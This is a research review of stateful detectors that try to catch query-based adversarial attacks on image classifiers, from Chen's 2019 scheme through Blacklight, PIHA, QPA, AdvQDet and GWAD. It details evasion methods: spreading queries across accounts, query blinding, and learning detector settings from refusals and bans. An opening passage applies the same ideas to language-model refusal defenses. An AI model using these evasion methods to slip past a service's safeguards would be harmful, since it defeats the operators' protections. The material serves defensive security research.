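Wrong refusals are harder to handle. Suppose a model refuses a legitimate medical question 20% of the time, independently on each try. Without the defense, a user who asks twice has a 4% chance of being refused both times. If the service repeats its first refusal, that chance rises to 20%, and asking a third time doesn't help. A user who rewords the question to explain why it is legitimate is also sending a close variant of a refused request, which the defense is designed to detect. The service could give such cases a slower, more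 careful check instead of refusing them automatically, but an attacker's variants would then get the same check.

Templates can make a new query look like a repeat of a refused one. A company that moderates an online forum might send the same 300 words of instructions thousands of times a day, each time with a new comment to classify. The model may refuse a few queries whose comments contain threats or abuse, and every later query then shares nearly all its text with a refused one. The defense would need to separate the fixed instructions from the part that changes, perhaps by discounting text that the same account has often sent without a refusal. An attacker could exploit that rule by placing a forbidden request inside a long passage that the account has already used for harmless work.

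## Counting similar queries per account in the 2019 Stateful Detection scheme

Stateful Detection, a 2019 scheme by Chen and colleagues, keeps a separate history for each account and bans an account that sends too many similar-looking images. They designed it for a service that returns only the top label, without confidence scores. The method worked for images, but it is still unclear how well a service can recognize variants of a text request.

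### From a picture to a ban

The feature extractor is an encoder, a small neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen's group trained the encoder on pairs made of a picture and an altered copy (rotated, shifted or brightened, for example) and on pairs of unrelated pictures. The training minimizes a quantity called the contrastive loss:

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(y) − E(z)‖²).

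Here E is the encoder, x′ is an altered copy of x, and y and z are unrelated pictures. The first term shrinks as the copy moves closer to the original. The second shrinks as the unrelated pictures move apart, and reaches zero once they are m apart. The group set m to √10, or about 3.2.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one. It flags the query if this mean is below a threshold, which Chen's group set for a false positive rate of 0.1% on the training images. Feng and colleagues later reported the threshold as 1.44.

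Suppose unrelated pictures lie 3 apart. A picture with one exact copy in the history then has a mean distance of 2.94 to its 50 nearest neighbours. The mean falls below the detection threshold of 1.44 only when at least 27 of the 50 are copies.

A larger number of neighbours, k, allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their queries further apart. But the detector cannot flag an account until that account has sent k queries. The threshold levelled off at about k = 50.

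After a detection, the service clears the account's history and bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. In the experiments, the attack continued with an empty history, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The number of detections therefore equals the number of accounts the attacker would lose.

If every ordinary query had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, an honest user would have a 63% chance of losing the account within 1,000 queries. The risk is probably lower for varied pictures, since one account's history holds far fewer possible neighbours than the 50,000 training images. It is higher for stills from a fixed security camera, which could trigger a ban within a minute if it submits one frame a second.

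### One detection per 51 queries

Chen's group tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with two attacks, the Boundary Attack and NES. In each trial the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original, staying just inside the region where the classifier gives that label. NES normally uses the classifier's scores, so here it estimated them by submitting 50 random variations of a picture and counting how often each label came back.

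| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Queries ÷ 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 6,376.5 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 288.6 |

The last column is the maximum. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, wrote the limit down formally. The detector needs k stored queries before it can judge the next one, and it starts again from zero after each detection, so Q queries can produce at most

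D ≤ Q/(k + 1)

detections, rounded down. With k = 3, for example, ten queries can set off at most two. (The NES count is slightly above the limit only because the query average is rounded.)

The detector therefore caught both attacks about as early as it could, but the number of detections is large mostly because the attacks are long. An attacker who knows the limit can also avoid detection, because an account that sends only 50 queries can never be flagged. Abandoning every account after 50 queries would require 295 accounts for an average Boundary Attack instead of about 288, and the service would never flag any of them.

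Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses someone else's image classifier for a different task, such as sorting medical images. Detections reached 83% to 97% of the maximum, or 68% to 89% when the attacker first developed most of the attack on a substitute model. This preparation saved the attacker many more accounts than the lower percentages suggest, because it also reduced the number of queries. In one test on pictures of skin lesions, it cut queries from 43,680 to 4,680 and detections from 805 to 78, with almost the same accuracy for the attacker. At the original detection rate, the shorter attack would still have set off only about 86 detections. The group did not test attackers who tried to evade the detector.

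Neither group tested plain repetition against a randomized classifier, but the limit also shows how the scheme would handle it. The 51st copy of a picture triggers a detection, so an attacker gets 50 answers per account. If each try has a 1% chance of success, one account gives a 39% chance of at least one success, and two give 63%. Collecting 800 noisy scores to compare two images would take 16 accounts. The limit therefore restricts plain repetition less than it restricts attacks that need thousands of queries.

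### Query blinding

Chen's group then attacked their own scheme with query blinding, which they named after blind signatures, a cryptographic method for getting a message signed without showing it to the signer. It takes two functions. A randomized blinding function b turns the attacker's image x into one or more altered images, each at least a distance ε from x:

b(x) = {x′₀, x′₁, …, x′ₙ}.

A revealing function r then estimates the answer for x from the answers for the altered images:

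f(x) ≈ r(f(x′₀), f(x′₁), …, f(x′ₙ)).

In the simplest version, the attacker changes an image's brightness and assumes that its label stays the same. The researchers tried eight alterations of this kind. They also trained an auto-encoder, a neural network that redraws an image in different ways while preserving its label. To make detection harder still, they reduced the number of variations NES submits at each point from 50 to two.

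| Blinding of NES | Success rate | Average queries | Detections | Share of maximum | Detections using pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small change | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 100% | 263 |
| Brightness, large change | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 100% | 60 |
| Pixel scaling, large change | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 100% | 88 |
| Contrast, large change | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 100% | 85 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% | 12 |

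Detections fell from 6,377 for the original NES to 264 because the attack was shorter, not because it evaded the detector, which missed almost nothing. When NES went back to 50 variations per point, blinding by pixel scaling set off 6,614 detections. The shorter attack also failed more often.

Blinding NES with the auto-encoder set off 97 detections on average, although the paper reports an average of at least a hundred for every blinded NES attack. The simple alterations averaged between 119 and 504 when the attack succeeded at all. Only the auto-encoder clearly helped NES evade the detector, avoiding almost two-thirds of the possible detections. It did about as well with the Boundary Attack, setting off 240 of a possible 670 detections. The researchers trained the auto-encoder to move images apart in pixel distance, and expected better results from an attacker who trained it against an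 imitation of the detector's encoder.

The last column of the table shows what the encoder contributes. After small alterations, comparing pixels worked just as well, because the altered images were still within the pixel threshold. After large ones, the encoder gave between 4.4 and 8 times as many detections. (The paper's text says 6 to 8 times, which leaves out the contrast result and rounds up the one for pixel scaling.)

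These averages cover successful attempts only. An attempt that failed after using all 200,000 allowed queries could use up as many as 3,921 accounts, although a sensible attacker would give up earlier. The table therefore understates how many accounts a blinded attack requires, especially for the alterations that usually failed.

Blinding works much better if the service returns confidence scores. Because scores are nearly linear over short distances, an attacker can submit two images some way from x and extrapolate back to the score at x. Chen's group confirmed that this lets NES succeed against their detector, and they left defending services that return scores to future work. Adding random noise to the scores might help. If the attacker extrapolates over 100 times the distance between the two images, the noise in the estimate is about 140 times the noise in one score, so the attacker would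 have to average a very large number of answers.

### What a delayed ban hides

The service keeps the encoder secret, but an attacker can learn about it from bans. The attacker can open an account, send 50 pictures and see whether the next one triggers a ban, which reveals whether the encoder places that picture close to the others. Chen's group calculated that the most efficient probing would yield about 5.6 bits of information per account, as much as five or six yes-or-no answers, from an average of 68 queries. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough to imitate the encoder.

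How much a delay hides depends on when the service carries out its bans. If it bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two (64, 128, 256 and so on), and no account can send more than about a million queries, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. But an account flagged at query 65 stays open until query 128, so an attacker might need only half as many accounts. Spacing the ban points 10% apart gives the attacker at most 10% more queries before a ban. The auto-encoder attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97, but each ban could reveal up to 6.7 bits.

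### The price of an account

The scheme does not stop an attacker who has enough accounts. Chen's group argued that the cost of opening hundreds of accounts to produce one altered image would deter attackers.

The paper also considers an attacker who uses a single account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait for the history to expire 97 times, which takes over a year. If the service instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated pictures. This takes about 970,000 queries, which cost roughly $1,500 at $1.50 per thousand. Without the defense, the attack would cost $20. At the cloud prices of the time, storing 10,000 encoded queries cost the defender less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

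The $1,500 matters only if new accounts are expensive. It comes to about $15 for each of the 97 detections, so an attacker who can get accounts for less than that will buy them. Part of an account's price is getting it past a text-message check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reported in December 2025 that vendors charged an average over a year of $0.26 per fake account for this in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, verifying 97 accounts costs about $25, $10 or $478.

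These prices cover phone verification on social media and shopping platforms. Fake accounts would cost more on a service that also requires a payment card. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

The same argument has since appeared in work on other attacks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) applies it to language models and suggests stricter identity or payment checks to make account histories more useful. *D-ADD* (2025), a detector for attackers who copy a model through its answers, accepts that they can spread queries over accounts, but notes that services commonly limit accounts per user by other means. It estimates that a good copy takes at least 6 million queries. At 51 queries per account, an attacker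 would need over 117,000 accounts, so even a very low price per account would add up.

### The 2023 re-test

Attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries than that, and the number has fallen since 2019. Feng and colleagues retested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, without disguising the queries. The attacker submitted one image repeatedly until the service banned the account, then sent the same image from a second account. If the second account got an answer, the service was keeping a separate history for each account, and the attacker could spread an ordinary attack across as many accounts as it needed.

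| Attack | Output the attacker sees | Goal | Average queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 680 | 14 |
| NES | Scores | Chosen label | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | Label only | Chosen label | 948 | 19 |
| HSJA | Label only | Chosen label | 1,063 | 21 |

Square succeeded on 98% of images, and the other attacks succeeded on all of them. Dividing the number of queries by 51 and rounding up gives the right number of accounts for every attack except NES, for which the result is one too low.

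The totals include about 50 queries and one account for the initial check. Without that check, the Square attack took fewer than 20 queries on average, so a typical attack fits on a single account and finishes before the detector can flag anything.

Part of the improvement since 2019 comes from easier conditions, because two of the attacks used scores and three counted any wrong label as a success. HSJA and QEBA give a fairer comparison because, like the 2019 attacks, they used only labels and had to produce a chosen one, although the test measured the size of the image changes differently. Both succeeded every time and needed about a fifth as many accounts as the best blinded version of NES.

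The scheme's protection is therefore roughly

cost of evasion ≈ (number of queries ÷ 51) × price of an account.

Phone verification for the 2023 attacks would cost about $0.50 to $5.50 at $0.26 per account, or about $10 to $104 at the Japanese price. The defender can try to change the limit of 51 queries per account or the price of an account, but better attacks keep reducing the number of queries needed.

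Feng's group thought that lowering k would cause too many false positives. Lowering it would also help little against the shortest attacks, because SurFree would need only 14 accounts even if a detector with k = 10 caught everything it could. Raising the price of an account means stricter checks on every customer. Blacklight makes the number of accounts irrelevant by keeping one query history for all users.

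### Attacks that leave no history

Changing k or the price of an account does not help against a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the adversarial example offline on a substitute model and leaves no history to inspect. These attacks often succeed because many adversarial examples work on more than one model. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that the attacker needs training data that closely resembles the target model's, and that a substitute for a large model is expensive to train.

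The query history is also useless if the attacker will accept any misclassified picture. The classifier in the 2019 tests was right 92% of the time, so someone submitting unrelated pictures would find an error after about 13 on average.

Chen's group proposed combining their detector with a stateless defense against transfer attacks, and tested one that trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated using several other models. The success rate of one simple transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. Feng's group also treated transfer attacks as a separate problem and left them out of the 2023 test.

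## One history shared by all users in Blacklight, and the 2023 test that defeated it

Blacklight, which Li and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2022, keeps one query history for all users and refuses any query that closely matches an earlier one, even one from a different account. For comparison, the group attacked Chen's 2019 scheme, switching accounts after every ban. In one run of 328 queries, the scheme flagged six and the classifier answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

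The 2019 scheme would be too slow if it kept all users' queries in a single history. Comparing one query with a million stored CIFAR-10 queries took 12 seconds, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Blacklight therefore uses a comparison that takes about the same time as the history grows.

### From a picture to 50 hashes

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each value x and then rounds the result into bins 50 levels wide:

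rounded value = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋.

Blacklight uses the rounded values only for comparison, and the classifier still receives the original picture. Blacklight lays the rounded values out in one row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments. (For the larger ImageNet pictures, the segments are 50 values long.) It then hashes each segment with a one-way function. Identical segments produce the same hash, but a difference in even one value produces an unrelated hash.

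Finally, Blacklight sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. The same picture always yields the same 50, but an attacker can't predict which segments they come from. Blacklight looks up each new query's 50 hashes in a shared table and counts how many of them match each earlier query. If any earlier query shares more than 25, Blacklight refuses the new one.

An attacker who pushes one value into a different bin alters at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so the fingerprint barely changes. But if every value moves by one level, about 2.4% of the values land in a different bin, and only about 62% of the segments stay intact. If every value moves by two levels, about 38% of the segments stay intact.

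An earlier draft by Li and colleagues contains a formula for what happens next. Suppose two pictures have N hashes each, of which D differ, and each fingerprint keeps S of them. The chance that the fingerprints share more than T hashes is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the group's CIFAR-10 measurements, the actual rate stayed close to this limit. The table applies the formula to Blacklight's normal threshold of 25 and to a looser one of 15.

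| Segments in common | Flagged at T = 25 | Flagged at T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 40% | 6% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 3% |

By this calculation, Blacklight would usually catch a copy in which every value had changed by one level, and usually miss one in which every value had changed by two. Li's group wanted a fingerprint this sensitive. In one of their tests, an ordinary image hash, which is designed to recognize altered versions of a picture, flagged over 10% of the harmless photographs. In another, it flagged 67% of the video frames.

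None of these experiments used a randomized classifier, but the design clearly limits exact repeats. An exact copy always matches, so each picture gets only one fresh answer until the service clears the history, however many accounts the attacker has. If the service clears it daily and each try has a 1% chance of success, 100 tries take 100 days. Slightly altered copies are harder to stop. Noise of ν = 0.02, one of the strengths that Qin's group tested, moves each colour value by around five levels, so alterations too small to spoil the attacker's average may still be large enough to avoid a match.

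### Results and costs in 2022

Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image classifiers, with 1,000 runs per combination (500 for ImageNet) and a limit of 100,000 queries per run. Each attack had to produce a chosen wrong label. Blacklight detected every attack, and none succeeded when it refused the flagged queries. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Success without defense | Average queries without defense | Queries flagged | Average queries to first detection |
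|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 100% | 12,621 | 98.3% | 2 |
| NES, using labels | 89% | 67,126 | 98.7% | 2 |
| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Boundary | 95% | 6,082 | 64.4% | 25 |
| HSJA | 100% | 1,205 | 97.1% | 7 |
| QEBA | 99% | 1,009 | 96.9% | 6 |
| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 96.8% | 8 |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 1,198 | 97.3% | 7 |

The share of queries flagged does not fully explain why every attack failed. If Blacklight missed 2.9% of HSJA's queries over a run of 100,000, the attacker would get 2,900 answers, more than twice what the attack normally needs. Those answers would probably be of little use, because an attack that estimates slopes needs answers for clusters of nearby pictures, which are the queries Blacklight refuses. The result also depends on how the attacker responds to a refusal. Li's group write that their attackers kept submitting queries, but Feng and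 colleagues say the earlier tests stopped at the first match. Either way, these eight attacks were not designed to work around refusals.

Blacklight needed little memory or processing time. A fingerprint takes at most 1.6 kilobytes, and a history of a million queries needs about 2 gigabytes. For CIFAR-10 images, the check added 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, or 0.4 milliseconds on a graphics card.

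At the normal threshold, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images on all four tasks. The rate was higher in more demanding tests: 0.37% for a million ImageNet pictures, 0.37% on average for Flickr photographs that shared a search keyword, and 1.74% for frames from videos of celebrities. Li's group removed exact duplicates before the Flickr and video tests, and counting those as flagged would raise the rates to about 1.7% and 7%. Exact duplicates are safe to answer when the classifier is deterministic, because the attacker learns nothing new from them, but a service with a randomized model would have to return the stored answer to be safe.

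### The group's own adaptive attacks

Li's group also tried to defeat Blacklight. When they added noise to the queries, or shifted, rotated and zoomed the pictures, Blacklight still detected every run that would have succeeded without the defense. Allowing changes to the final picture of up to three times the usual limit worked better, and Blacklight detected only 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HSJA attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 shared hashes raised these rates to 100% and 80%, but 0.74% of ordinary queries then triggered a false alarm.

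Their most elaborate attack used refusals to work out Blacklight's settings, and then changed each query just enough to alter its hashes. It succeeded in up to 25% of runs without the salt in the rounding step, and in none with it. In a further test, they gave the attacker the settings. The queries escaped detection, but the attack failed because the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped the search. Li's group concluded that an attacker cannot both avoid detection and make progress.

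### The daily reset

A patient attacker can stop at each refusal and resume after Blacklight clears its history. In the group's tests on CIFAR-10, the fastest successful attack, HSJA, needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years at one reset a day.

HSJA needs about 1,200 queries without a defense, so the estimate works out to just over one useful answer per day. It applies to an attacker who doesn't try to space out the queries. It also measures the time to the first success, not the total number of successes, because queries based on unrelated pictures don't match each other. An attacker could work on a thousand pictures at once and finish them all in about the same three years, though the service might well have replaced its classifier by then.

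### The 2023 test

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested six attacks against four stateful defenses, with 100 samples for each combination and a limit of 100,000 queries. The defenses ran normally, and the attacker didn't need to know which one was in place. Two of the four keep a separate history for each account: Chen's scheme, which an attacker could defeat with a couple of dozen accounts, and IIoT-SDA, a malware detector for industrial devices that refuses matching queries.

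The remaining two defenses, Blacklight and PIHA, each keep one history for all users and refuse queries that match it. PIHA is a 2023 design by Choi, Shin and Choi. The version that Hooda and colleagues tested blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, sums the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. Its fingerprint therefore depends on the broad layout of colours rather than on exact runs of pixel values, as Blacklight's does.

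The ordinary versions of all six attacks failed completely against Blacklight. Only the Square attack improved much with query blinding, which randomly rotates, shifts and zooms queries. Feng's group then modified the attacks to learn from refusals, a method they named Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The table gives the modified attacks' success rates and, for Blacklight, the average number of queries in brackets.

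| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 83% | 92% |
| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 99% | 87% |
| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 76% | 91% |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 95% | 96% |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 67% | 100% |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 90% | 46% |

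With only 100 samples, each percentage is somewhat uncertain, but a repeat of the Blacklight test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave success rates within four points of these. Against IIoT-SDA, five of the six modified attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. (SurFree had already reached 91% without any modification.)

An attacker can pick whichever attack works best, so the highest figure in each column matters most. By that measure, both shared-history defenses failed on both sets of images. Blacklight still gave some protection on ImageNet when the service returned only labels and the attacker wanted a specific wrong label. HSJA and QEBA, the two attacks for that case, failed half the time, and the average query counts exclude those failures.

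The extra cost to the attacker was small. Commercial image services charged about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, and Feng's group estimated that the defenses added roughly $1 to $18 in fees to each successful attack. HSJA on ImageNet was the most expensive case. NES on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defense and 1,540 with Blacklight, a difference of less than a dollar. HSJA on CIFAR-10 averaged 1,615 queries and needed no resets, so Li's three-year estimate does not hold for an attacker who adapts.

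### What a refusal gives away

The modified attacks worked because every refusal reveals something about the similarity rule. With enough of these yes-or-no signals, an attacker can keep queries just different enough to be answered. Li's group had seen attacks fail because their queries were either too similar to pass or too different to be useful. The 2023 results show that most of these attacks could succeed with queries between those extremes.

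An attacker can also get this information more cheaply from refusals than from bans. In Chen's scheme, an attacker learned about the detector by getting banned, and lost an account each time. Blacklight only refuses the query, which does little harm to an innocent user but also lets an attacker continue after paying about a tenth of a cent.

A shared history can also reveal what other users have submitted. If someone submits a picture for the first time and it is refused, they learn that another user has probably sent a nearly identical picture since the last reset. A malicious user could submit widely shared pictures first so that other people's copies are refused. Neither group tested for these side effects.

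Feng's group considered hiding the refusal behind a random label or noisy scores, but expected an attacker to recognize such replies by their statistical pattern. A random label could also give a wrong answer to a user who isn't attacking and simply submits the same unaltered picture twice. Returning the stored answer, as Wang's group preferred, avoids that problem.

### Changing Blacklight's settings

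Feng and colleagues also tested whether different settings would restore the protection. Lowering the number of hashes needed for a match from 25 to 15 raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because they automatically spaced their queries further apart. With other segment lengths and rounding steps, and the false positive rate held at 0.2%, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time.

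NES still succeeded 99% of the time when the fingerprint was replaced with PHash, an established image hash, and 96% of the time with another, Facebook's PDQ. Combining Blacklight with PIHA helped more. It lowered the success rates of five of the six attacks by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with Blacklight alone, but Square still succeeded 95% of the time. Using two detectors also increases the number of false positives.

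The same weakness appeared in a small test on text. The TextFooler attack replaces words with synonyms to mislead a classifier of film reviews. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. An adaptive version succeeded on 78% of 100 reviews, but changed 20% of the words on average. A reader might well notice that many changes, so this is weaker evidence than the image results. Some later image detectors have resisted the 2023 attack.

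### Detection against false positives

A defender who loosens the similarity rule to catch widely spaced queries runs into the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues analysed. Their upper limit on the detection rate takes the following form. Suppose the attacker adds random noise δ to a picture, with standard deviation β in each value. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures and α the false positive rate. The feature extractor may stretch distances by any factor between K_L and K_U. Then

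detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)),

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the attacker's two pictures.

This limit is too loose to explain Blacklight's failure. It restricts detection only when the attacker's queries are about as far apart as unrelated pictures. Li's group found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than that, and at such distances the formula allows a detection rate of nearly 100%. Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% changes the distance in the formula by less than 1%. The proof also assumes that the feature extractor responds smoothly to changes in the picture, and Hooda's group acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for Blacklight or PIHA.

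In their measurements of the two defenses, a defender facing noisier attack queries had to accept more false positives to reach the same detection rate. On ImageNet, both defenses did worse once β rose above 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels.

Wider spacing has a cost for the attacker too, because it makes slope estimates less accurate. Hooda's group confirmed this by following slopes estimated at different values of β. Those based on wider spacing increased the classifier's error less. (The theorem they offer in support can't be right as printed. With β = 0.01 and 50 samples, the estimate it describes would be about 7% as long as the true slope, but the theorem says the two lengths are almost certainly close.)

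A stateful defense can therefore slow an attack even when it misses most of the queries, because it leaves the attacker with poorer information. The 2023 test suggests that this effect is minor for NES on CIFAR-10, which needed about 1.7 times as many queries as without a defense. The effect appears larger for HSJA and QEBA on ImageNet, where half the attacks had not succeeded within 100,000 queries.

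### Ten million queries a day

A defense with a low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. If the defense catches all 1,000 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 ordinary queries. Only about 9% of the 11,000 flags are correct.

| False positive rate | Ordinary queries flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
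|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.9% (looser threshold in the 2023 test) | 90,000 | 1.1% |
| 1.74% (video frames in the 2022 test) | 174,000 | 0.6% |

At these rates, a single flag is poor grounds for banning an account. Even just refusing flagged queries would leave 10,000 ordinary queries a day unanswered at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is acceptable for someone sorting holiday photographs, who can ignore a missing label, but not for a security camera, which doesn't work properly if it loses frames.

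The false positive rate also depends on the size of the history, because each new query has more chances to match something by accident. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures when the history was never cleared. If every pair of pictures is equally likely to match by accident, the rate grows in proportion to the number of queries between resets, so with 10 million queries a day and daily resets it would be nearly 4%. Clearing the history every hour would lower it to about 0.15%, but the 1,092 resets that HSJA needed would then take about six and a half weeks instead of three years.

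## Three newer detectors and a 2026 test that added random cropping

The 2023 attack defeated Blacklight and PIHA by keeping each query just far enough from its nearest stored neighbour to avoid detection. In response, designers of later detectors changed the evidence they use. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links similar queries into a graph and evaluates the whole graph. AdvQDet still searches for one close match, but uses an encoder trained to match similar queries even when they have been disguised. Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD) analyses the difference between each query and the one before it.

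### Graphs of similar queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, kept PIHA's image features and its single history for all users. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided that the similarity exceeds a minimum derived from ordinary pictures. The similarity of two queries is the share of hashes they have in common. Each connected group of queries G then gets an anomaly score:

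score(G) = sum of the similarities along all links in G.

The designers summed the similarities in each group instead of averaging them because an adaptive attacker can lower each similarity but still has to send many queries. A group of 200 attack queries linked at a similarity of 0.3 scores about 60, while ten nearly identical holiday photographs linked at 0.9 score about 8. A statistical outlier test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then examines their shape. Attack queries typically cluster around one picture, move a step and cluster again, while ordinary similar pictures form less regular groups. When the designers removed the neural network, the average false positive rate in one test rose from zero to 5.3%. QPA refuses queries in any group it classifies as malicious.

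In one run of the 2023 attack on an ImageNet classifier, no query was close enough to an earlier one to count as a match by itself. The group's score still kept rising, and the attack ran out of options after 614 queries. Across four image datasets, the 2023 attack succeeded 4.1% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA. All six versions of the attack failed every time on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the Square version succeeded 20% of the time and the QEBA version 18%. The neural network examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and some attacks on small images finish within ten.

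Judging groups also reduced false alarms. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, QPA flagged 0.23% of queries and Blacklight 31.7%. (Blacklight's designers had measured a much lower rate on video frames after removing exact duplicates.)

The drawback is that QPA reacts more slowly, needing about 20 queries on average to detect an ordinary attack. If it took as long to detect someone repeatedly sending the same picture to a randomized classifier, that person would get about 20 fresh answers, compared with one under Blacklight. At a 1% chance of success per try, 20 tries give an 18% chance of at least one success.

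### An encoder trained against disguise

Wang and colleagues built AdvQDet on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into 512 numbers. The group adapted it by training 20 extra inputs, called prompt tokens, which the encoder processes together with every picture. For each training picture they made two altered copies, i and j, and minimized

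−log [exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)].

Here s_ij is the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the two copies, the sum runs over the other copies in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when copies of the same picture are much closer to each other than to copies of other pictures. Half of the training loss came from ordinary alterations. For the other half, the group added adversarial changes to the copies to teach the encoder to recognize a picture even when someone was trying to hide it.

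AdvQDet compares each new query with every user's earlier ones. If the similarity exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.90 for larger ones, it returns the stored answer to the most similar earlier query. In the group's tests, none of seven ordinary attacks succeeded on any of five image datasets. All six versions of the 2023 attack also had a 0% success rate on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and AdvQDet detected the attack after about three queries on average. When the group let an attacker study the encoder, AdvQDet still found a match within the first five queries.

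With such an encoder, the history takes a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to search. A hundred queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes, even at reduced precision. Comparing one query with a million others took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, so comparing it with all 100 million stored queries would take about a quarter of a second. Wang's group suggest approximate search methods, which avoid comparing every pair.

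### The angle between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, designed GWAD to examine the changes an attacker makes from one query to the next. If x_i is the current query, the latest change is δ_i = x_i − x_{i−1}. GWAD calculates the cosine of the angle between successive changes, which the designers call delta similarity:

DS = (δ_{i−1} · δ_i) / (‖δ_{i−1}‖ × ‖δ_i‖).

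A value of 1 means that two successive changes point in the same direction, and −1 means that the second reverses the first.

The supplement to *Mind the Gap* explains why attacks leave a pattern in DS values. HSJA estimates a slope by adding random changes u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same picture. With thousands of pixel values, independent random changes are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long. If their length is L, the differences u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂ have a dot product of −L² and a length of √2 × L each, so DS is −0.5. NES tries each random change in both directions, which produces many values near −0.71. Unrelated pictures also average about −0.5, but their values vary widely (the standard deviation is about 0.39 on CIFAR-10), so GWAD needs many values to tell an attack from ordinary use. It sorts the last 256 into a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as ordinary traffic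 or one of six attacks.

GWAD detected each of the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time in a test on classifiers not used to train it. An attacker could try to break up the pattern by inserting harmless queries between the attack queries. An extended version, GWAD+, first screens out pictures that don't resemble earlier ones. It detected three attacks at least 98.9% of the time despite such insertions.

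DS is undefined when two queries in a row are identical, because the change between them is zero and has no direction. A service with a randomized classifier would need a separate rule for these repeats.

### The 2026 evaluation

Ali, Azad and colleagues chose these three detectors for *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026) because, by their account, each was claimed to hold the 2023 attack to a 0% success rate. QPA's own results support that claim only on ImageNet. The group reran the Square version of the attack with 700 queries per image. According to the paper's supplement, it never succeeded against AdvQDet. It succeeded against QPA on 4% of images, or 7% after four restarts.

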